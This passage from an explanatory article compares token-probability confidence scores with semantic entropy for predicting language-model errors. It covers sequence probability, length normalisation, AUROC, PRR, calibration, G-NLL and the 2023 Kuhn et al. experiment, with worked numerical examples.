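# Semantic uncertainty in language models: measuring confidence over tokens or over meanings

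## Confidence scores and how they are judged

Semantic uncertainty is how much the answers that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) might give to a question differ in meaning, regardless of wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a way to measure it. The idea is part of the wider field of uncertainty quantification, which aims to give each answer a number that predicts whether it is right. Users need such a number because wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. A system can use it to decide when to withhold a doubtful answer, pass it to a person, or search for evidence first.

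Confidence scores come from two main sources. A model computes a probability for every word it writes, and the scores that take the least computation reuse those probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues instead have the model answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. Researchers disagree about which approach predicts errors better, and the usual name for the dispute, "token-level versus sentence-level", makes it unclear what they disagree about.

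### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through its network, whose last layer, the softmax, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*.

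Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole string, its sequence probability:

$$p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $s_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch*. If "George" has probability 0.80 and "Eliot" then has 0.95, the answer "George Eliot" has a sequence probability of 0.76. The answer "It was George Eliot" might have token probabilities of 0.15, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, whose product is 0.13. The author's name is no less certain in the longer answer, and the score is lower almost entirely because the model seldom opens with "It". Longer answers also tend to score lower because every factor is at most 1. Many scores therefore divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens (length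 normalisation).

The program can pick the next token by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or by sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Repeated runs with sampling can therefore give different answers. The temperature, $T$, controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens it to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

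Sampling temperature matters for any score that relies on samples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made the sampled answers more varied but less accurate, and that their uncertainty estimates worked best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Earlier work had used a temperature of 1.0 for a rival score, which by their measurements would have weakened it considerably.

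Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its outcomes:

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

When two outcomes each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the maximum for two outcomes. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 nats, and when they are 1 and 0, it is zero. Researchers can't compute the full sum for a model's answers because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so they estimate the entropy from a sample of answers.

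### Three choices behind every score

Computing entropy requires a list of possible outcomes, and the phrase "token-level versus sentence-level" doesn't specify that list. It conflates three choices that the designer of a score can make separately.

Confidence scores differ in the unit they apply to: a token, a single claim inside a longer text, or a whole answer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) lists some thirty scores by the level at which they work. Sequence probability works for both whole answers and claims, since multiplying only the probabilities of the tokens in a claim gives a score for that claim. Scores also differ in whether they treat strings or meanings as outcomes, and in how many answers the model has to generate, which accounts for much of the computation.

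Sequence probability scores a whole sentence, so "token-level" is the wrong name for it if the term refers to the unit being scored. (Shorinwa and colleagues do call one of their four families of methods "token-level", and let the families cover answers of many sentences.) But it still treats each string as a separate outcome, even when two strings mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The sequence probability of "Paris" is only 0.5, which makes the model look unsure, although the two answers that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9. Entropy falls from 0.94 nats over the three strings to 0.33 over the two meanings. Sampling more answers does not remove this gap by itself, because entropy over strings still counts every wording as a separate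 outcome.

| Score | Unit scored | Outcomes | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | One answer, or a claim in it | Strings | One |
| Sequence entropy | The question | Strings | Several |
| Semantic entropy | The question | Meanings | Several |
| Claim-conditioned probability | A claim, or one answer | Alternative tokens, compared by meaning | One |

The last row is included as an exception to the expected pattern. Claim-conditioned probability replaces individual tokens with the model's alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes, so it accounts for meaning without needing a second full answer.

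The dispute is clearer when framed as one between token-probability scores and meaning-level scores. A token-probability score uses only the probabilities of the tokens in one generated answer. A meaning-level score depends on how much several sampled answers agree in meaning. Some scores, such as sequence entropy and claim-conditioned probability, fit neither description.

Measuring confidence over meanings can still require access to token probabilities. Semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same, normally uses them to calculate the probability of each answer, then adds up those probabilities within each group. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore classes it with the methods that need a model's internal numbers, except for versions that work from text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language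 models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used a text-based version on GPT-4, whose output probabilities the researchers could not obtain at the time.

### Confidence in an answer, uncertainty about a question

The "unit" column of the table does not distinguish confidence in an answer from uncertainty about a question. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write $C(x,\mathbf{s})$ for the confidence in a particular answer $\mathbf{s}$ to a question $x$, and $U(x)$ for the uncertainty about the question, which is the same whichever answer the user receives. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the French capital again. The probability of "Paris" is a confidence, while uncertainty concerns the whole distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and the rest.

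Uncertainty can change while confidence in the leading answer stays the same. If an answer has probability 0.6 and a single rival has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If forty rivals have 0.01 each instead, the entropy is 2.15 nats, but confidence in the leading answer is still 0.6. Conversely, when six of ten samples name one city and four name another, $U(x)$ is the same for both cities, though only one can be the capital. Lin and colleagues therefore object to predicting the correctness of a particular response from $U(x)$, as Kuhn and colleagues do, and report that confidence was the more reliable indicator in their tests. Much of the literature ignores the difference and treats uncertainty as negated confidence. That is harmless for many purposes, but comparing sequence probability with semantic entropy means comparing a score for an answer with a score for a question, and either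 might perform better for that reason alone.

Vashurin and colleagues describe P(True) as the probability a model assigns to the option "True" when asked in a second prompt whether its answer is true. Verbalised confidence is a figure, such as "80% sure", that the model writes when prompted for one.

### Ranking: AUROC and PRR

To test a score, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, grade each response, and check whether the wrong responses received the higher uncertainty. Their usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The sentence that defines AUROC in Kuhn and colleagues has "correct" and "incorrect" the other way round. It is evidently a slip, since they treat higher values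 as better.) For a set $W$ of wrong answers and a set $R$ of right ones, with uncertainty scores $u$, the calculation is a count over pairs, in which, as in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), a tie counts as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|W||R|}\sum_{i\in W}\sum_{j\in R}\left[\mathbf{1}\{u_i>u_j\}+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}\{u_i=u_j\}\right]$$

Five invented answers are enough to work it by hand.

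| Answer | Confidence | Uncertainty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | Right |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | Right |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | Wrong |
| D | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| E | 0.40 | 0.60 | Wrong |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. E has higher uncertainty than all three right answers. C has higher uncertainty than A and B but lower uncertainty than D. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

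AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. Translations and summaries are good or bad by degrees, and a researcher who wants an AUROC for them has to pick a cut-off on some measure of quality. Vashurin and colleagues call the cut-offs in the literature "quite arbitrary" and blame them for results that nobody can compare across papers. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio, PRR. It starts from a curve: discard the most uncertain answers first and plot the average quality of those that remain. PRR then compares the area under that curve with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order, which an oracle with the quality grades would choose:

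$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, 60% of the five answers are right. As E, D, C and B are dropped in turn, the share of right answers among those left becomes 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%. The oracle drops both wrong answers first, so its series is 60%, 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%. A random order stays at 60% on average. Using the mean of each series to approximate the area gives 80.3 for the score, 87 for the oracle and 60 for chance. The PRR is the score's gain over chance divided by the oracle's gain, which is 20.3/27, or about 0.75. Chance corresponds to a PRR of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so 0.6 is a respectable PRR but a poor AUROC. A negative PRR means that the score orders answers worse than chance would.

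### Calibration

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Miscalibration is commonly measured by the expected calibration error. To compute it, answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, weighted by the size of the bins.

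The five confidences in the table average 0.75, but only 60% of the answers are right, so the score is overconfident. Squaring each confidence gives roughly 0.90, 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.16, which average 0.60, matching the share of right answers. This is a weak check, because calibration has to hold at each level of confidence, and five answers are too few to test that. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. Any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, which is why a score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated.

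Conversely, confidence scores can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated for a model that is right 60% of the time. Giving all five answers this confidence makes every pair a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both faults, and lower scores are better. It is 0.18 for the original confidences, 0.15 for the squared ones and 0.24 for the constant.

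Sequence probability may rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. In the earlier example, "It was George Eliot" scored 0.13. This doesn't mean the answer had a 13% chance of being right, because much of the remaining probability went to other ways of naming the same author. If the amount lost to other wordings is similar across questions, the scores can still rank answers well. Entropy is not a probability, so converting 0.33 nats to a chance of error requires data. Vashurin and colleagues do this by using a set of graded answers to fit a rising curve from raw score to expected quality, which preserves the order of the answers.

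Because of these difficulties, most comparisons of scores report how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues rejected the Brier score because it would have required the total probability of every possible phrasing of the right answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC, a ranking measure, because verbalised figures are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

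In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that AUROC is less interpretable than calibration and less useful in deployment. They also complain that developers have stopped reporting calibration. They found no figure for it in the public documents of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yona and colleagues give more weight to AUROC, because a user who wants to avoid errors has to know which answers are wrong. They simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that errs 25% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 and above. The AUROC values they gathered from the literature on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend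 on how the simulation distributes its scores, but they give an idea of how many more correct answers a user could keep if AUROC rose by a few hundredths.

A score's ranking matters more than its scale for predicting errors, because a developer with graded examples can correct the scale afterwards, but no order-preserving correction will improve a bad ranking.

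## The case for token probabilities

Token-probability scores differ in how they combine the probabilities of an answer's tokens into one number. The method used can determine which of two answers looks more reliable, even when both mean the same thing.

### The scores and their inputs

Researchers usually report sequence probability as a negative logarithm, which turns a product of many small numbers into a sum:

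$$-\ln p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

A lower sum means more confidence. Strictly, the sum has to include the token that marks the end of the answer. Without it, the figure for "Paris" reflects the total probability of all answers that begin with "Paris", including "Paris or Lyon". Common practice is to leave out the end token, according to *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025).

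Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised version. As a probability, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its reciprocal is the perplexity:

$$\bar p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)^{1/N},\qquad \mathrm{PPL}(\mathbf{s})=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step.

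Other scores summarise the same token probabilities differently. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes their plain average among its baselines, because one unlikely token lowers an average less than it lowers a product. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which scores computer code, includes the lowest token probability, because a single unlikely token may mean the output is unreliable.

All of these use only the probability of the token the model chose. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) counts that as a weakness, because it ignores the alternatives. Token entropy includes them by applying the entropy formula to the whole distribution at position $i$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary:

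$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid s_{<i},x)\ln p(v\mid s_{<i},x)$$

*LProp* (2026) defines mean token entropy as the average of $H_i$ over the answer, and maximum token entropy is the largest value. Both need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, though the entropy scores in *Functional Entropy* use only the most probable tokens at each position.

To estimate sequence entropy, Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, average the negative log-probability of $M$ sampled answers, here without and with length normalisation:

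$$\hat H=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln p(\mathbf{s}^{(m)}\mid x),\qquad \hat H_{\text{norm}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_m}\ln p(\mathbf{s}^{(m)}\mid x)$$

They worked on translation and speech recognition and combined the predictions of several trained models, but the same formulas apply to a single model. Their second estimator averages the token entropies along each sampled answer. It may vary less when there are few samples, and with only one answer it reduces to mean token entropy.

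*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced the software library that Vashurin and colleagues used for their benchmark. The paper rates sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy as needing little computation, and sampled sequence entropy and semantic entropy as needing a lot. With ten samples, a common number, the latter two methods require the model to generate eleven answers (one to show and ten to compare) instead of one.

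### What the scores assume about length

Suppose a model has to name the capital of France. Its first token is "Paris" with probability 0.6, "The" with 0.3 and one other token with 0.1. After "Paris" it stops. After "The" it can write "The capital of France is Paris", whose six tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model is certain to stop at the end of each answer, and that each token after the first has only one alternative, which takes the remaining probability.

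| Score | Inputs at each position | "Paris" | "The capital of France is Paris" | More confident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Chosen token | 0.60 | 0.24 | Short answer |
| Length-normalised probability | Chosen token | 0.60 | 0.79 | Long answer |
| Perplexity | Chosen token | 1.67 | 1.27 | Long answer |
| Lowest token probability | Chosen token | 0.60 | 0.30 | Short answer |
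| Mean token entropy | All tokens | 0.90 | 0.28 | Long answer |
| Maximum token entropy | All tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |

The probabilities of the sentence's six tokens multiply to 0.24, and the sixth root of that is 0.79. The short answer therefore has the higher sequence probability, but the sentence scores higher after length normalisation, even though a grader would mark both right. The entropy of the first token is 0.90 nats for both answers, because it doesn't depend on which token the model picked. The sentence's average entropy is only 0.28 nats because its other five tokens are more predictable.

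Sequence probability treats every token as another chance to go wrong. That suits a long calculation, in which one bad step ruins the result, but not a sentence whose extra words only repeat the question. Length normalisation instead assumes, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, that expected uncertainty does not depend on sentence length. High-probability tokens can therefore offset a low-probability one. Adding four tokens of probability 1 to the example sentence would leave its sequence probability at 0.24 but raise the normalised figure from 0.79 to 0.87. *MARS* (2024), a paper on weighting tokens by meaning, points out that normalised figures are also no longer true probabilities. In this example, the two answers would have a combined "probability" of 1.39.

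Length normalisation also affects sequence entropy. If three of four samples are "Paris" and the fourth is the full sentence, the plain estimate is 0.74 nats and the normalised one is 0.44. Four samples of "Paris" would give 0.51 either way, so the paraphrase raises the plain estimate and lowers the normalised one, even though all four samples name the same city.

### Why one answer may be enough

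Token probabilities are practical because they can be used without generating extra answers or running a second model to compare them. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) aims to avoid generating even one full answer, and looks for usable estimates in its opening tokens.

A token-probability score also applies to the particular answer the user receives. Malinin and Gales ranked translations and speech transcripts by the probabilities of the chosen tokens and by the entropies at each position, and found that the chosen-token probabilities worked clearly better. Their PRR was 0.46 on English–German translation, compared with 0.28 for the entropies, and 0.66 on clean speech recordings, compared with 0.61. They argue that entropy relates to the chance of an error at a given position, while a token's own probability relates to the chance that this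 particular token is the error. A translator often has several good words to choose from, so entropy reflects alternatives that have little to do with the quality of the chosen one. Adding further candidate outputs to the estimate made no difference or made it worse.

These were specialised models from 2020, and their outputs can be reworded in fewer ways than a chatbot's. Still, the result weakens the complaint that token probabilities ignore the alternatives, since ignoring them may work better for judging a single output.

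A handful of samples can also lose information that the probabilities retain. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.90 on another. Ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time on the first question and about 35% of the time on the second. When all ten samples agree on both questions, a score that only counts agreement gives both zero uncertainty, while the token probabilities still rank the second as more uncertain.

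Scores based on token probabilities can't be computed without access to those probabilities. Sequence probability needs them only for the chosen tokens, and providers are more likely to release those than the full distribution.

### The argument from scoring rules

Earlier work used sequence probability as a baseline without a theoretical justification. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives one from scoring rules.

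A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast after the outcome has occurred. The rule is proper if honest probabilities give the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if nothing else gives a penalty as low. To get a measure of uncertainty, use the model's distribution both as the forecast and as the source of outcomes, and compute the expected penalty. (The full derivation has another term, for doubt about whether the model's parameters are right. Estimating it would mean comparing many possible models, so Aichberger and colleagues leave it aside, as earlier work did.)

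The logarithmic score penalises an outcome $\mathbf{s}'$ by $-\ln p(\mathbf{s}'\mid x)$, and its expected value is the sequence entropy. The zero-one score gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the most probable string, $\mathbf{s}^*$, and 1 if it is anything else. Its expected value is therefore the chance of drawing some other string:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\log}]=-\sum_{\mathbf{s}'}p(\mathbf{s}'\mid x)\ln p(\mathbf{s}'\mid x),\qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{0\text{-}1}]=1-p(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x)$$

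In the Paris example, the zero-one uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Ranking questions by $1-p(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by $-\ln p(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x)$, the negative log-likelihood of the most likely answer. The old baseline and sequence entropy can therefore be derived by the same method, using different penalties.

Searching every string for the most probable one is impossible in practice. Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy answer instead, and call the resulting score G-NLL:

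$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\max_{v}p(v\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable string. Suppose the first token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first option and produces a string with a probability of 0.30, while the other string has a probability of 0.36. In a simulation of 2,000 distributions small enough to enumerate, with twenty possible tokens and strings four tokens long, the greedy string usually gave an accurate estimate of the maximum string probability, while estimates of entropy still varied substantially after several samples.

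They also derive how many samples are enough to estimate each quantity to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. When the samples come from the model's own distribution, the conditions for the most likely string (left) and for entropy (right) are:

$$M\ge\frac{1}{P_\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta},\qquad M\ge\frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $P_\varepsilon$ is the total probability of the strings whose log-probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest, and $b-a$ is the range of log-probabilities over all strings. In the Paris example, estimating the maximum to within 0.5 nats with 95% probability takes five samples. For the same accuracy, the condition for entropy requires 738 if the log-probabilities span 10 nats, though this is a worst-case guarantee and a typical estimate would need far fewer. The comparison is about how easy each quantity is to estimate,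 not how well it predicts errors, so a rough estimate of the more informative quantity could still give the better ranking.

The derivation also gives no reason to prefer the zero-one score. The case for the logarithmic score is stronger. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that it is strictly proper and that developers typically train language models by minimising it. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast with the same most likely string gets the same expected penalty.

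The derivation also gives no reason to prefer strings to meanings. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-one score works equally well on groups of answers with the same meaning, where it equals one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. Counting only the two wordings above, the score for Paris would be 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 instead of 0.4. They concentrate on strings because finding the most likely meaning takes several samples, which would cancel the saving in computation. Their case for strings therefore depends on that saving and on how well G-NLL performs.

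### How well G-NLL predicted errors

Aichberger and colleagues tested it on trivia questions, elementary maths problems and questions people typed into Google. They used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version. The models answered in short phrases or in full sentences. They compared it with five other scores, all forms of sequence or semantic entropy, using ten samples per question at a temperature tuned on separate questions.

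G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best alternative, a form of semantic entropy that only counts the samples in each meaning group, had 0.707, and plain sequence entropy had 0.677. G-NLL came first in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method, though its lead was statistically significant in only five. Among the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty, average accuracy was 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best alternative. The gain is small, but G-NLL used one answer instead of ten samples.

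G-NLL lost all three comparisons on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model and both comparisons on full sentences from Falcon Mamba. The losses on the instruction-tuned model weaken the case for token probabilities, because people mostly use instruction-tuned models and often get full sentences from them. For full sentences from instruction-tuned models, the published figures average 0.597 for G-NLL and 0.613 for the counting form of semantic entropy. For full sentences from pre-trained models, G-NLL does better, with 0.637 against 0.598. None of these figures is far above what guessing would score.

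The set-up also suited G-NLL because the researchers graded the greedy answer, whose probability G-NLL measures. Part of G-NLL's lead may come from this match, which would be absent in a system that shows users a randomly sampled answer.

### Paraphrases, unimportant words and length

The most basic objection to token probabilities is that they divide a model's confidence among different wordings of one answer. Aichberger and colleagues concede that G-NLL does not explicitly account for meaning. They suggest that the probability of the most likely string may track that of the most likely meaning, but leave the question to later work. A developer can reduce the problem by asking for a short phrase, which can be worded in fewer ways. When a language model graded the answers, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.73 on short phrases and 0.56 to 0.65 on full sentences. The semantic scores also fell, so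 variation in wording can't fully explain the drop.

Token-probability scores also give every token the same weight, whether or not it matters to the answer. In the Paris sentence, "The" accounts for 85% of the negative log-probability, and "Paris", the only word that answers the question, for less than 4%. Aichberger and colleagues reply that most tokens are nearly certain and add little to the sum, so the total depends mainly on the few unlikely ones, which they consider more informative. That works when the unlikely token is a name or a number, but if it is the opening word of a sentence, the sum overstates the uncertainty about the answer.

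Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, looked for a better way to summarize token probabilities. In a cascade, a small model answers the easy questions and passes the rest to a larger one, so the small model's confidence determines how often the larger model runs. They found that a sum or an average can hide one very uncertain token among many predictable ones, so they tried quantiles of the token probabilities, with the lowest probability as the extreme case. No single quantile worked on every dataset, but a rule trained on several quantiles did better than the sum or the average. Quantiles still don't identify which words matter. In the Paris sentence, for example, the lowest probability belongs to "The". Other methods address this by weighting tokens by their relevance to the answer.

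The defenders disagree about how to handle length. Gupta and colleagues report that a plain sum tends to send long answers to the larger model regardless of quality, while an average over-corrects and sends short ones. In the experiments of Aichberger and colleagues, length normalisation made G-NLL worse in all 18 combinations, by no more than 0.015 on short phrases but by 0.02 to 0.12 on sentences. They argue that averaging dilutes the unlikely tokens. Malinin and Gales, however, found that normalisation helped, raising the PRR from 0.31 to 0.47 on English–German translation and from 0.27 to 0.67 on recordings of meetings. *LM-Polygraph* reports both patterns for a single model, with sequence probability doing better than perplexity on conversational questions and worse on translation.

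The likely explanation is how each task is graded. Speech recognition is usually scored by errors per word, which is already an average over length, and a translation can earn partial credit. A factual answer is normally right or wrong as a whole, and one wrong token can make it wrong. Averaging the token log-probabilities therefore suits a grade that is itself an average, while summing them suits an all-or-nothing grade. This gives defenders of token probabilities a workable response to the length problem for short factual questions, where a plain sum does well. The response doesn't extend to long answers that mix several facts with a lot of filler, because the sum still grows with every extra word.

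## The case for measuring uncertainty over meanings

Sequence probability and sequence entropy both treat two wordings of the same answer as competing outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues argue against measuring uncertainty over strings for this reason. Their argument depends on one premise about users and another about language.

### From strings to meanings

One premise is that people who ask a factual question care about what the answer means and care little about its phrasing. If a model splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", that uncertainty doesn't matter to them.

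In language, many strings can share a meaning, which has no equivalent in most machine learning tasks. An image classifier chooses among labels that exclude one another, so any probability it gives one label counts against the others. A language model also has to divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though the two answers mean the same thing.

If both premises hold, entropy over strings counts harmless variation in wording as uncertainty. Computing entropy over meanings avoids this, but it requires a rule for when two strings count as the same outcome. Kuhn and colleagues write $E(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{s}')$ for the relation "means the same as" and treat it as an equivalence relation. Every string is then equivalent to itself, the order of comparison makes no difference, and if one string matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third.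 Any such relation sorts the possible strings into classes that do not overlap, so each class $c$ corresponds to one meaning. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of the strings in its class:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{\mathbf{s}\in c}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of this distribution:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other, given the question. The test has to include the question because "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." They use a smaller language model to make these judgements, and they estimate the entropy from the sampled answers.

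Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the definition with two distributions over answers to that question:

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over strings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the first row every answer means something different, so grouping leaves the entropy at 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94 nats. The second row is the earlier Paris example, in which two of the strings have the same meaning. The rows differ only in what the strings mean, so no score that uses only the three probabilities can distinguish the first, where the model's probability is split mainly between two cities, from the second, where most of it is on one.

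### When wording distorts a ranking

Entropy over strings is the sum of semantic entropy and the average uncertainty about wording within each meaning:

$$H(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=\mathrm{SE}(x)+\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,H(\mathbf{s}\mid c,x)$$

In the second row of the table, the entropy of 0.943 nats is the sum of 0.325 for the meaning and 0.618 for the wording. The wording term can't be negative, so entropy over meanings never exceeds entropy over strings. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024), which applies the same idea to the transmission of messages, states this inequality as its first lemma.

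Variation in wording adds to the entropy over strings, but if it adds the same amount for every question, the ranking of questions by uncertainty doesn't change. It makes entropy a worse predictor of errors when the amount varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model is certain of the answer to one question but has five equally likely ways to phrase it, and is evenly split between two one-word answers to another. Entropy over strings is 1.61 nats for the first question and 0.69 for the second, so it wrongly ranks the first as more uncertain. Semantic entropy is 0 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

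The argument therefore also depends on the empirical premise that variation in wording is only weakly related to whether an answer is right. If models varied their wording more when their answers were wrong, removing the wording term would discard useful information. Checking this premise requires tests on graded answers.

### What users care about

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, give the premise about users a basis in decision theory. They assume that each task comes with a measure $S(\mathbf{s}',\mathbf{s})$ of how good an answer $\mathbf{s}'$ is when the true answer is $\mathbf{s}$. The model should choose the answer with the best expected value under its own distribution, and its uncertainty is the expected loss that remains even with that choice:

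$$R(x)=\min_{\mathbf{s}'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{s}\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[-S(\mathbf{s}',\mathbf{s})\right]$$

Suppose $S$ is 0 when the two answers share a meaning and −1 when they don't. The loss is then one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. This loss is 0.5 in the first row of the table and 0.1 in the second. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledged that this zero-one score would work equally well on groups of answers. Decision theory thus supports grouping by meaning for a user who wants a correct answer in any wording, but it gives no particular reason to use entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other meanings.

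Wang and Holmes also describe tasks in which sameness of meaning is the wrong criterion. In style transfer, for example, a model is asked to rewrite a text in a different style, so the wording is what matters. The criterion can also fail on ordinary questions. A model can be certain of an answer but mention different supporting facts each time, so that few of its answers imply one another. If ten samples all name Paris and each adds a different fact, strict equivalence puts them in ten classes. Counting the samples equally, their entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though all ten give the same correct answer.

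The premise about users is therefore most likely to hold for questions with one short expected answer. The two studies that made semantic entropy well known tested it mainly on such questions.

### The 2023 experiment

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The models were only pre-trained, not instruction-tuned. They answered about 8,000 TriviaQA questions from memory and about 8,000 conversational questions from CoQA about passages they could read. For the main results, Kuhn and colleagues computed the scores from ten sampled answers per question and graded a separate answer. They counted that answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer.

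They compared semantic entropy with four other scores. Two were sequence entropy with and without length normalisation. The third, lexical similarity, was the average overlap in wording between pairs of samples. The last was P(True), in a version that shows the model its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them is true. These are the results for the largest model:

| 30-billion-parameter OPT | TriviaQA | CoQA |
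|---|---|---|
| Share of answers graded right | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of length-normalised sequence entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
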